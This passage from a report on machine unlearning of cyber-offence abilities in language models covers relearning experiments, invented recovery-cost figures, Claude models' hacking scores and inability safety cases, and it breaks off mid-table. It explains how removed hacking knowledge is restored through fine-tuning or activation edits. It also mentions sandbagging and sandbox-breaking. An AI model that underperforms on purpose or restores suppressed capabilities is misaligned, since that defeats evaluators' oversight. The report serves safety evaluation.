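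Someone could object that success with notes or tools shows that the notes and tools are dangerous, not the model. Wei and colleagues excluded outside information from their study partly for this reason. O'Brien and colleagues similarly point out that if a model can find hazardous text with a search engine, a person could too, so the model adds little. This argument is stronger for a chatbot that passes information to a person than for an agent. A person who finds a description of a flaw may not be able to exploit it, while an agent might exploit it on many machines.

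### How quickly removed knowledge returns

Further training can reveal knowledge that no prompt brings out, but it can also teach the model something new. The contents of the training text help to show which has happened. If a model regains its knowledge of attacks after training on text that doesn't mention them, the training can't have taught it that knowledge.

In 2024, Łucki and colleagues ran this test on Zephyr-7B, mainly with the biology part of WMDP. RMU had lowered the model's score from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on ten passages from the retain set, which doesn't contain the hazardous material, raised it to 61.6%, and after 1,000 passages the model had recovered completely. Negative preference optimization was somewhat more robust, with the model scoring 52.7% after ten passages. The researchers also restored the RMU model's full score by altering its activations as it ran, without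 changing any weights, so the knowledge was evidently still there. They focused on biology because RMU lowers the cyber score by much less, which makes the cyber results noisier.

Łucki and colleagues also describe a study from the same year by Deeb and Roger, who trained models on some of the removed facts and tested them on others. RMU and two other methods failed to keep the tested facts hidden, even though the training facts didn't reveal them.

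Filtered models resist relearning for much longer. O'Brien and colleagues' models still resisted after up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of training on hazardous biology text. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. But every protection, alone or combined, failed when the researchers trained the models further and then supplied the relevant abstract with each question.

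These results may not carry over to hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. Hacking also draws on general programming skill. Their models were not trained as agents and were tested only with questions.

Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity in their recovery test for GRAM, which gives each subject a removable module. They trained each model on about 0.5 million tokens of the removed subject, then measured how well it predicted text on that subject. The training mostly reversed the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a model as uncertain as possible about the forget set. Filtered models and GRAM models with the module switched off recovered less.

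Half a million tokens is about one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues say that it represents "a limited adversary" and expect more data to restore some knowledge even in filtered models. They also used the same amount for every model size, so the larger models received less test data relative to their original training data. This probably explains part of why the larger models resisted recovery better.

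### How little data a hacking agent needs

O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good training text, not paying for computing. The WMDP questions and text collections cost over $200,000 to make. Training data can be much cheaper in cybersecurity because software can check whether a flag is correct. An attacker can run an agent on practice tasks, keep the attempts that worked and train on those.

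Wei and colleagues trained a model on only 33 of its own successful attempts. After moderate training, it solved more of the held-out tasks than before. Training on 486 recorded attempts from CTF-Dojo, a collection of practice tasks for agents, produced gains of up to 11.6 percentage points. Both studies used ordinary agents rather than unlearned models, so their results don't show how quickly lost knowledge returns.

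An evaluator who trains a model only on its own successful attempts has nothing to train it on if it solves no practice tasks. The evaluator might then wrongly conclude that the ability can't be recovered, when training on another model's successful attempts would restore it.

Wallace and colleagues had a much larger budget but gained little. They trained gpt-oss-120b on 264 CTF tasks, and its success on a separate set of professional-level tasks rose only slightly, by an amount that could be chance. Training on a stronger model's successful attempts didn't help either. Most of the failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively as an agent, so it probably had less to gain from more practice.

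If the original model is already well trained and hardly improves, a large gain by the unlearned model is probably recovery of the unlearned capability. If the original also improves a lot, much of the unlearned model's gain may come from learning to use the scaffold.

### Recovery cost

Recovery cost is the amount of computing an unlearned model needs to regain the original model's score. Let $S_M(C)$ be model $M$'s success rate on the hacking tasks after further training that uses an amount of computing $C$, and let $s_0$ be the original model's success rate before any further training. Then

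$$R(M) = \min\{\,C : S_M(C) \ge s_0\,\}.$$

The number becomes meaningful beside the cost for a filtered model, which has to learn the material for the first time:

$$\text{relative recovery cost} = \frac{R(\text{unlearned})}{R(\text{filtered})}$$

A value near 1 means the unlearned model takes as long to recover as a model that never saw the material. A value near 0 means most of the ability was still there. The following figures are invented. All three models train on the same data, which doesn't include the test tasks.

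| Further training, in GPU-hours | Original | Unlearned | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 18% | 10% |
| 20 | 34% | 30% | 13% |
| 100 | 36% | 35% | 21% |
| 400 | 37% | 37% | 30% |

The unlearned model reaches 30% after 20 GPU-hours and the filtered model after 400, so the unlearned model needs 20/400, or 0.05, times as much compute to recover. Rathi and Radford found a 13-fold difference between their RMU and filtered models, a ratio of about 0.08, but they measured prediction of medical text rather than task completion.

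In the invented example, the original model also gained 4 points in the first 20 hours, so some of the unlearned model's 12-point gain probably came from ordinary practice. To find out whether the lost knowledge has returned, evaluators should compare the unlearned model with the original after the same training. The unlearned model is still 4 points behind at 20 hours and catches up only by 400 hours. The fixed target of 30% is the right one for judging how dangerous the model is, because an attacker doesn't care where the improvement came from.

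Few evaluators will have a filtered model to compare with. They could instead measure how much training the original model needs to learn a security subject that is certainly new to it, such as software released after its training ended. If the unlearned model recovers the removed subject much faster than the original learns the new one, it probably retained some knowledge of the removed subject. The comparison requires subjects of about equal difficulty, which is hard to establish.

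### How large a budget to allow

A developer could object that any model can learn to hack with enough training, so an unlearned model will always fail a test that puts no limit on training, however well the unlearning worked. Łucki and colleagues accept that relearning is unavoidable. Their evidence against unlearning is that knowledge returns at a "disproportionately fast rate". Measuring how much training a model needs to recover the skill can therefore distinguish a model whose knowledge was hidden from one whose knowledge was removed, even though both eventually reach the same score.

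A relative cost doesn't show whether an attacker could afford the training, so the evaluator needs to choose an attacker and test up to the limit of that attacker's means. Wallace and colleagues assumed a technically skilled group with millions of dollars' worth of computing, able to retrain gpt-oss-120b but not to build a similar model from scratch. Wei and colleagues assumed someone with $36 and no outside help.

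By this standard, even the strong result for filtered models covers only modest attackers. O'Brien and colleagues report that their training took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. That would cost about $150 at the roughly $4.50 an hour per chip that Wei and colleagues' figures imply for the older H100. O'Brien and colleagues say that 300 million tokens "is not a very large amount", and that someone able to train for 100 steps could easily continue for thousands more.

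The number of attempts needs a separate limit. An attacker with a copy of a program can attack it repeatedly in private, but repeated failures against a live website may lock an account or alert the site's owner. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss-120b would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of their professional-level CTF tasks. They thought that might be practical for searching open-source code but would deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

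How hard testers should try depends on how much access users have to the model, as well as how much money. Someone who uses a model through a company's website can supply notes and try again, but usually can't retrain it. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model. The developer of a closed model may therefore care most about whether prompts, notes and tools can restore the unlearned ability, while the developer of an open model also has to consider retraining.

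An attacker will use the cheapest elicitation method that works. If a few pages of notes restore an unlearned model's hacking score, it matters little that retraining would have been expensive.

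## Frontier models with deliberately limited cyber training, and how they scored

The closest evidence from commercial models comes from Anthropic, which says it limited the cyber training of some Claude models and has published their hacking scores. Anthropic describes choices it made during training, not changes to a finished model, so this is not a test of unlearning. It also published no scores for matched versions trained without those limits. The scores do show how well a model can hack when its developer has tried not to make it good at hacking.

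### The attempt to reduce cyber ability in Opus 4.7

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview and test new cyber safeguards on weaker models first. It released Claude Opus 4.7 a week later. In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, which means lowering them more than its other abilities. Anthropic claimed only to have experimented, and the post doesn't give a result, but press coverage such as Bathgate's *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’* described the model as toned down. The post doesn't give a method either. Anthropic could have filtered the training text, left out hacking exercises, penalised successful attacks or applied some form of unlearning.

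Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym, where an agent has to reproduce known flaws in real software, slightly below Opus 4.6's 73.8%. The score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, fell further, from 83.7% to 79.3%, although Anthropic had not said it wanted to reduce that ability. The CyberGym baseline is also uncertain, because *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives an earlier score of 66.6% for Opus 4.6. If a change in test conditions can move the same model's score by 7 points, a drop of 0.7 points is little evidence of reduced ability. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi judged the two models' cyber abilities to be similar.

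Anthropic may have reduced Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities even though its CyberGym score stayed flat. Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, so its score might have risen if Anthropic had left its training alone. Opus 4.8, the next model in the line, reached 78.8%. If Opus 4.7 would have scored 78% without the intervention, then the intervention lowered its score by about 5 points, but if it would have scored 73% anyway, the intervention had no effect. Distinguishing these cases requires the matched version's score.

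Anthropic also put filters around Opus 4.7 that block high-risk cyber requests, and it invited security professionals to apply for access for legitimate work. A company can lift a filter for a customer it trusts, but successfully reducing the model's cyber abilities through training would have affected defenders and attackers alike.

### What Anthropic left out of Opus 5's training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model in July, provides the fuller evidence. Anthropic writes that it "did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks" and that any hacking skill probably comes from general improvements. It had already described its smaller Sonnet 5 as not optimised for cyber capabilities.

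The statement about Opus 5 covers its training tasks but not its training text. The model was trained on public internet data, among other sources. Anthropic mentions cleaning and filtering this data but doesn't report removing material about hacking, so Opus 5, unlike a filtered model, was probably trained on a great deal of it. If Anthropic's account is right, Opus 5 wasn't deliberately trained to hack but kept most of the knowledge, which unlearning with RMU is meant to remove. A good score for Opus 5 would suggest that an agent can hack without having practised, but it wouldn't show that an agent can hack without the knowledge.

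### The scores with safeguards off

Anthropic ran the tests below with its cyber filters disabled, because a low score with the filters on may only reflect blocked requests. Claude Fable 5, for example, passes cyber requests that its filters catch to Opus 4.8, and so performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on them in Anthropic's tests. Mythos 5, in the fourth column, was Anthropic's strongest hacking model when it came out.

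The last column gives the share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 that Opus 5 closed. For complete Firefox exploits, this is

$$\frac{52.4 - 8.8}{88.4 - 8.8} \approx 0.55.$$

| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average capability flags out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
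| Firefox, attempts with at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| Firefox, attempts with a complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets fully taken over | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

The ExploitBench totals come from 410 attempts per model, ten at each of 41 flaws. In the last five attempts at each flaw, the test software prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. Opus 5 produced a complete exploit in about 24% of attempts and Mythos 5 in about 32%. OSS-Fuzz is Anthropic's own test, in which the model must find a flaw in open-source software without being told where to look, and then exploit it.

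CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can carry out a multi-stage operation in a simulated network with defensive monitoring and simulated employees. Anthropic used only nine of its challenges, so the 9-point difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is less than one challenge's share of the score.

On ExploitGym, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 approached Mythos 5 when each attempt had a two-hour limit.

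### The UK AI Security Institute's results

The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on its three simulated networks, allowing 100 million tokens per attempt. Anthropic reproduces the institute's conclusion that Opus 5 performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.

Opus 5 completed The Last Ones, the company network, in 8 of 10 attempts. No model has completed Doing Life, where Opus 5 had the best single attempt but a lower average than the two Mythos models. Only Mythos Preview has completed Cooling Tower, the industrial system (in 3 of 10 attempts), but Opus 5 got through more of its steps on average than Mythos 5 did.

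Ten attempts at one network give only a rough success rate, and a model's score can change between versions. According to R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5*, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and a newer version in 6 of 10. The institute's results are good evidence that Opus 5 was in the same range as the Mythos models, but they aren't enough to rank models this close.

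The institute judged Opus 5 capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once it has access. The institute's simulated networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, which an agent may be able to exploit through persistence and ordinary system administration, without writing a difficult new exploit. That could explain why Opus 5 kept up with Mythos 5 on these networks but fell behind on Firefox. It doesn't explain why Opus 5 scored 13 points lower than Mythos 5 on CyScenarioBench, which also tests long operations.

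### Evidence that withholding cyber training held back exploit development

SecurityWeek reported at the launch that Anthropic presents the gap in exploit development as deliberate. The table gives this some support. Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 on the early stages of an attack but fell behind on the last ones. In the Firefox test, 218 of Opus 5's 250 attempts gained at least partial control, and 131 of those 218 (60%) became complete exploits, compared with 98% for Mythos 5.

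General ability, as Anthropic measures it, doesn't seem to account for the whole difference in exploitation. Anthropic combines each model's results on general tests into a capability index. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, reports an index of 162.1 for Opus 5 and 161 for Fable 5, the generally available counterpart of Mythos 5. Opus 5 was no weaker overall by this measure, yet its rate of complete Firefox exploits was 36 percentage points lower than Mythos 5's. R&D World gives Mythos Preview, an older model, a lower index of 158.3 but a Firefox score of 70.8%, which is 18 points above Opus 5's. The indices come from separate reports and may not be perfectly comparable.

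Failing late in an attack is weaker evidence that limited cyber training held a model back than it looks, because the last stages are harder and a weaker model will tend to fail there whatever its training left out. Opus 4.8 turned only 13% of its partial successes on Firefox into complete exploits, so it trailed Opus 5 in the same way that Opus 5 trailed Mythos 5. Opus 5's lack of cyber training can't explain why it did better than Opus 4.8.

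Opus 5 may also trail Mythos 5 by more than it appears to in the early stages. Anthropic takes the Firefox results to mean that Opus 5 is nearly as good at finding vulnerabilities, but that test supplies the crashes and gives partial credit for using one to gain some control. The OSS-Fuzz test does require the model to find a flaw, but Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 all scored between 76% and 80% on it, which may be too close to the test's ceiling to show differences between them.

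### Evidence that general progress supplies the skill anyway

Opus 5 came out eight weeks after Opus 4.8. It produced 99 complete exploits on ExploitBench, compared with 2 for Opus 4.8, and its Firefox success rate was six times as high. If Anthropic's statement is accurate, Opus 5 made these gains without deliberate training on cyber tasks. In that case, it hardly matters whether Opus 4.8 had such training, because Opus 5 did much better without it.

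Better programming is a plausible cause. An agent that has learned to work through a large codebase, run tests and fix its own errors can use the same skills to develop an exploit. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of progress in autonomy and programming. The institute's evidence includes OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which performed about as well as Mythos Preview in its tests. On expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

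General progress could explain why two companies reached the same level within a few weeks, but so could both companies having trained their models on hacking. The institute's comparison can't distinguish between these explanations without information about training. Models with similar totals can also have different strengths. According to R&D World, on the first version of ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 120, but GPT-5.5 led by 22 to 12 on the Linux kernel.

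The two explanations are compatible. General progress may raise every model's hacking ability, and practice on cyber tasks may raise it further, especially in exploit development. A developer deciding whether to withhold cyber training would want to know how much that practice adds.

### Why the scores can't separate the causes

Let $T$ be the effect of any cyber training that Mythos 5 had and Opus 5 lacked, $S$ the effect of model size, and $O$ the effect of all other differences in training. Assuming the effects simply add up, the Firefox gap in percentage points is

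$$88.4 - 52.4 = 36.0 = T + S + O.$$

One measured gap can't determine three unknown numbers. Cyber training could account for all 36 points, or for none of them if size accounts for 30 and other differences for 6. $O$ could also be negative, because Opus 5 is newer and may have benefited from better general training, and then $T$ and $S$ would total more than 36.

Model size is another plausible explanation for Opus 5's weaker exploitation. thezvi accepts that avoiding cyber training was part of the reason but suspects that size mattered too, because a larger model may gain more on the hardest tasks than on everyday ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* lists the model at half the price of Fable 5, which suggests that it is smaller, though price is only a rough guide to size. If thezvi is right, two models could have the same capability index and still differ on exploit development,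 since the index averages over many easier abilities.

The size of the training difference behind $T$ is also unclear, because Anthropic doesn't say in the cyber section of the Opus 5 report what cyber training Mythos 5 received. If Mythos 5 received little or none, $T$ is close to zero and withheld training explains almost nothing.

Comparing Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 has a similar problem. The two may be closer in size because both belong to the Opus line, but Anthropic developed Opus 5 later and improved its training in many ways at once. The rise in hacking scores shows the combined effect of those improvements. To measure the effect of withholding cyber training, we would need to know what Opus 5 would have scored with it.

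### Releases after Opus 5

In July, thezvi predicted that keeping a model Opus-sized and untrained on cyber tasks "won't work for long" as a way to limit its hacking ability. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the report. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had put Mythos 5.1 well ahead of Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the new model also costs 40% less to run than Opus 5.

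Anthropic didn't mention in its summary of the cyber results whether it had again withheld cyber training from Opus 5.5. If it had, the model's scores would be the best evidence yet that general progress improves cyber performance. If it hadn't, they would suggest that cyber training makes a large difference.

Anthropic tightened its safeguards as its models' scores rose. Sonnet 5 had produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench and completed 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench challenges. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits* that its successor, Sonnet 5.5, was the first Sonnet model to ship with the cyber limits Anthropic had reserved for its best models. This suggests that Anthropic no longer relied on its smaller models being weak at hacking.

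In November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and tested it on rediscovering 1,829 published vulnerabilities. It found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). CIOL's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Fable and Mythos Models With Faster Coding, Lower Costs* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 14.4% more than Mythos 5.1, which puts Mythos 5.1 at about 78%, slightly below Opus 5.5. The test measures finding flaws, where Opus 5 had already come close to the Mythos line, so it gives little evidence about exploit development. The models may also have been trained on descriptions of some of the flaws, since all of them were public.

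Help Net Security reports that while training the same release, Anthropic also limited gains in abilities that could speed up AI development, such as designing better language model architectures. The company says these abilities stayed roughly level with those of Opus 5.5, while related ones such as agentic coding were unaffected. If that is accurate, a developer can hold back one technical skill while related skills improve, which is what Anthropic had attempted with hacking in Opus 4.7. But the comparison is again with a different model, so the size of the effect remains unknown.

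### Other developers

Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a section on cyber offence and an outside evaluation by Irregular. Its abstract describes 23.8 trillion tokens of "curated" training text but does not mention removing cyber material. The safety result it highlights is that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

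Reflection trained Beam on software engineering, competitive programming and command-line use. If the UK AI Security Institute is right that hacking ability comes increasingly from programming and autonomy, this training would give Beam much of that ability even if Reflection had filtered out all text about attacks. The refusal rate doesn't measure that ability, and refusals protect against misuse of an open-weight model only until someone removes them by retraining, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss-120b.

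## Whether unlearning can support a claim that a model cannot hack

Before releasing a model, a developer may have to persuade a regulator or its own board that the model is safe enough. Companies in hazardous industries such as nuclear power and aviation do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The simplest safety case for an AI model rests on an inability claim, which is a claim that the model lacks the capability to cause a given harm. A developer might hope to cite unlearning in support of such a claim, since unlearning is meant to remove capabilities.

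### The cyber inability template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model adds no unacceptable risk of cyberattack. The developer breaks that claim down until each part is specific enough to test. Inability here means that the model can't do a task even with no safeguards around it.

The developer first lists risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer can focus on the easiest ways to cause serious harm, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This only works for known types of attack. For new types, the developer has to promise to monitor for them after release, revise the safety case if they appear, and take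 the model offline in an emergency.

Next, the developer chooses proxy tasks that are safe to run and on which success correlates with success at real hacking. Goemans and colleagues use two sets of CTF tasks, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. Each set needs a threshold. In the example, the model must not raise the non-expert's performance to that of a cybersecurity apprentice, so someone has to measure how well non-experts and apprentices each do without the model. A developer might be tempted to choose tasks that its model is bad at. Goemans and colleagues list this among the "defeaters", the ways a step could fail, and suggest having outsiders check the choice.

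The developer then chooses the evaluation settings, in which the model can work alone, work with some human oversight, or assist people in a controlled experiment. Tests with people aren't enough by themselves, because a skilled attacker might build an agent that achieves more than a person could by chatting with the model.

Finally, the developer runs the tests. To support the claim that the model cannot hack, scores below the threshold must reflect the model's best performance. The evaluators might have made too little effort, or the model might have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Training the model on examples of solved tasks helps to rule out both, although a government's hackers may have better examples than the evaluators.

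Low scores in every setting support the claim that the model can't do the proxy tasks, which in turn supports the claim that it doesn't turn the non-expert into an apprentice. If the same holds for the other risk models, the developer can conclude that conventional attacks pose no unacceptable risk. *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of this work, adds that confidence should fall as scores approach the thresholds. More capable models will also need arguments about safeguards.

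### The argument from unlearning

The template does not depend on why the model lacks the ability. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes direct inability arguments, in which evaluators test the dangerous action or something close to it, from indirect ones, which show that the model lacks a skill the action is assumed to require. The cyber template is a direct argument, while an argument from unlearning is indirect.

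Google DeepMind has published an indirect argument about a different danger, that a model could cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the company argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't do this because it would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and enough awareness of its own situation, and tests on proxy tasks showed that it lacked at least one of these. The reviewers praise the argument for being unusually explicit, but it depends on both abilities being necessary, a claim DeepMind supported with published findings and its own threat modelling.

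For hacking, the indirect argument needs five premises:

1. The forget set covers knowledge that the attack needs.
2. Unlearning removed that knowledge and didn't merely suppress it.
3. No general skill, tool or document can replace it.
4. The evaluators tried as hard as a real attacker would.
5. The result holds for the version that the developer deploys, for as long as people can use it.

If all five are true, the model can't carry out the attack. Goemans and colleagues point out that their own template treats each claim as simply true or false, and suggest attaching probabilities. Suppose a developer is 90% confident in each premise. If the premises are independent, the chance that all five hold is

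$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

If the premises are not assumed to be independent, the probability that they all hold could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. A developer who is fairly sure of each premise may still be far from sure of the conclusion, although a premise can fail without an attack taking place.

### Whether the forget set covers the attack

An attack takes several steps, so a developer can prevent it by removing the knowledge needed for one indispensable step, without removing everything the model knows about hacking. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) suggests that some cyberattacks may be impossible for a system that doesn't know certain things about the server's operating system, however capable it is otherwise.

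The difficulty is that most targets can be attacked in several ways. Let each route $r$ to the target be the set of facts and skills it uses, and let $K$ be the knowledge that unlearning removed. The attack is blocked only if

$$K \cap r \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every route } r.$$

An attacker might enter a company's network through outdated software, a configuration error or a reused password. If unlearning removes everything the model knew about exploiting outdated software, the other two routes remain open. Removing knowledge that every route shares would be better, but that knowledge tends to be ordinary, such as how an operating system handles files and accounts. System administrators need it, so a developer would normally put it in the retain set.

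This premise is most plausible for a narrow attack that can be carried out in only a few ways, such as turning a particular kind of browser memory flaw into a working exploit, and least plausible for cyberattacks in general.

### Whether the knowledge is gone

A developer could defend this premise by showing that the unlearned model takes about as long to relearn the subject as a filtered model does. Most relearning experiments so far suggest that unlearned models relearn faster. Shankar and colleagues report that Łucki and colleagues also traced the entire effect of unlearning to between 0.9% and 2.4% of a model's weights. Disabling those weights raised scores on hazardous knowledge by at least 10 percentage points for every method tested.

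If users can't access the weights, however, the developer can defend the weaker claim that no prompt will bring the knowledge out. Shankar and colleagues sort attackers into those who can only send prompts, those who also know the model's architecture or how the developer unlearned it, and those who have the weights. Suppression may stop a casual user who only sends prompts, but it may not stop one who runs an automated search for prompts that work. Shankar and colleagues compare the usual evaluations to a security test that checks whether a lock is engaged without trying to pick it.

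### Whether something else can replace it

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, give the strongest case against this premise. They argue that the risk comes mainly from general reasoning and the ability to write code. An agent can examine an unfamiliar system, infer its weaknesses and devise an attack that was not in its training data. It can also look up information while it works. Removing written examples of exploits leaves these abilities in place, especially for obscure software absent from that data.

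They are equally doubtful about methods that edit a model's internal activations, as RMU does. An agent's behaviour develops over a long series of actions, and an edit that works on short passages may fail in situations it wasn't designed for.

Their position paper includes no experiment with a filtered or unlearned agent. A developer could reply that reasoning may replace some knowledge much more easily than other knowledge. Writing an exploit for a well-defended browser takes far more expertise than working out that a password is stored in a readable file. Exploit development is also where Claude Opus 5 trailed Mythos 5 most clearly. Anthropic says it didn't deliberately train Opus 5 on cyber tasks, though other differences between the models could explain the gap.

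Neither side can settle the matter without elicitation tests on an unlearned model.

### Whether the evaluators tried hard enough

Goemans and colleagues argue that how much effort evaluators need to make depends on the attacker in the risk model. A test for misuse by beginners may need only modest effort. For the most capable attackers, evaluators should keep improving prompts, tools and further training until the gains become small, and then watch public leaderboards for better methods. Goemans and colleagues also recommend setting the threshold conservatively, because some attackers keep their methods secret.

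Clymer and colleagues want developers to show a margin of safety, meaning that the model fails even at much easier versions of the dangerous task. Their example of a model unlikely to cause a catastrophe is GPT-2, an early and very weak language model.

This kind of margin can be misleading for an unlearned model. GPT-2 failed because it was weak at everything, and a page of notes wouldn't have changed that. An unlearned model is supposed to keep its general ability, so it may fail both the easy and hard versions of a task because it lacks one fact, and pass both once it is given that fact. The evaluator should therefore also measure the margin by how much help the model needs to succeed, such as a hint, a manual or a hundred hours of retraining.

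### Whether the result still holds

Developers often continue training a model after testing it. This later training could restore what unlearning removed, as training on harmless text has done in some experiments. Evaluators have to test the version that users will get, after all training is complete.

An unchanged model may still become able to hack if someone publishes a better scaffold or a document that supplies the missing knowledge. Clymer and colleagues therefore tie every safety case to a deployment window, a set period after which the developer must make the case again. They also want independent auditors to keep checking the case during that period and to withdraw approval if the evidence changes.

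For unlearning in particular, they suggest testing regularly whether the facts have come back, by training the model on related questions and answers. If the model has relearned the facts, the developer would erase them again or reset the model's memory. This could matter for an agent that keeps notes between tasks, since it might gradually build up its own replacement for the forget set.

### Three uses of the evidence

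The most ambitious use of unlearning is to cite it as proof that a model cannot hack, and the evidence for this use is the weakest. The first three premises are hard to establish without hands-on tests, and they are no longer essential once the developer has run those tests. If the unlearned model breaks into the test systems, the inability claim is false, whatever the model's exam score. If it fails despite a thorough effort, the direct argument supports the claim without relying on unlearning.

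A second use is to explain a low hands-on score, which can make the score more credible. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks it equally likely that a model can or can't do a set of tasks. Let $h$ be the chance that the test would miss the ability if the model had it. After the model fails, the probability that it is truly unable is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5h} = \frac{1}{1+h}.$$

If a poor scaffold or prompt might hide the ability one time in five ($h = 0.2$), this gives a probability of 83%. Suppose the original model succeeds with the same scaffold, the control-unlearned model does nearly as well, and the unlearned model fails mainly on tasks that experts had marked in advance as needing the removed knowledge. A poor scaffold then no longer explains the failure, so the evaluator might lower $h$ to 0.05, which raises the probability to 95%.

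Unlearning can also make a low score less credible. There is no particular reason to suspect that an ordinary weak model has a hidden ability, but an unlearned model has been trained to do badly on text about hacking and may still have the ability. If nobody has tried to restore it, the evaluator might set $h$ at 0.4, which lowers the probability to 71%. Unlearning therefore strengthens the claim that a model cannot hack only when the developer also publishes recovery tests.

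The least demanding use is as one protective layer among several. In the earlier invented example, unlearning lowered the success rate on CTF tasks from 30% to 18%. No one could call that inability. But suppose the developer also has a filter that blocks 90% of attempts. If the two work independently, the success rate is

$$0.18 \times 0.10 = 1.8\%,$$

compared with 3% for the filter alone. Independence is doubtful, since someone who phrases a request innocently enough to pass the filter may also avoid the kind of text that unlearning affected. And if someone steals the weights, the filter disappears. The success rate returns to 18%, and perhaps to 30% after some retraining. Unlearning at least stays with the stolen copy, which filters and account checks don't. To get that benefit, the developer has to guard the original model more closely than the unlearned one.

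Clymer and colleagues class unlearning as a control argument, which depends on restrictions the developer has imposed, rather than an inability argument. They rate its possible strength as weak to moderate and say that developers must combine it with other arguments. They explain that many ways around a developer's restrictions don't require specific facts, and that removing the skills involved might damage the model's general reasoning.

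They are more optimistic about very capable systems, and rate unlearning as strong on scalability because even such a system may be stuck without a particular fact. That seems right only for facts the system can't work out or look up, and an agent with web search can look up a lot.

### What the Frontier Model Forum asks of cyber assessments

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives the view of an industry group whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members broadly agree on two danger points. One is a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. The other is a model that can carry out whole attacks by itself. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues still considered the second speculative and left it for future research.

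The forum advises developers to combine several evaluations rather than decide from a single test. It also advises them to check whether the model removes known bottlenecks, the steps that now hold attackers back. It lists five: planning an attack, discovering a flaw that defenders don't know about, writing complex malware, gaining further privileges inside a system, and attacking a well-defended target without human help. The forum recommends comparing the model's performance on these with what other available resources already offer.

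It also distinguishes benchmarks that test knowledge from those that test practical capability, and lists the WMDP paper under knowledge. By that classification, a WMDP-Cyber score is at most one piece of evidence and doesn't directly measure any of the five bottlenecks.

According to the forum, developers often test a model before adding safeguards, again afterwards, and once more as close to release as possible. If the safeguard is unlearning, the first two rounds would compare the original model with the unlearned one, a comparison missing from the published research. A developer would still need to add a control-unlearned model.

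The forum's members evidently don't rely on unlearning yet, since the report describes it as largely experimental and not widely used against offensive cyber capabilities. The report lists unlearning as one of many possible measures, alongside refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and restricted access. It says developers generally use several at once but doesn't prescribe a combination.

### A served model and a published one

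A developer who publishes an unlearned model's weights would make a different claim from one who serves the same model through an interface and doesn't let users train it further. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives sample wording for both claims. The first is that the system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". The second is that restrictions prevent harm, and that nobody will steal the weights or modify the system to get around those restrictions.

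| | Served through an interface, without fine-tuning | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
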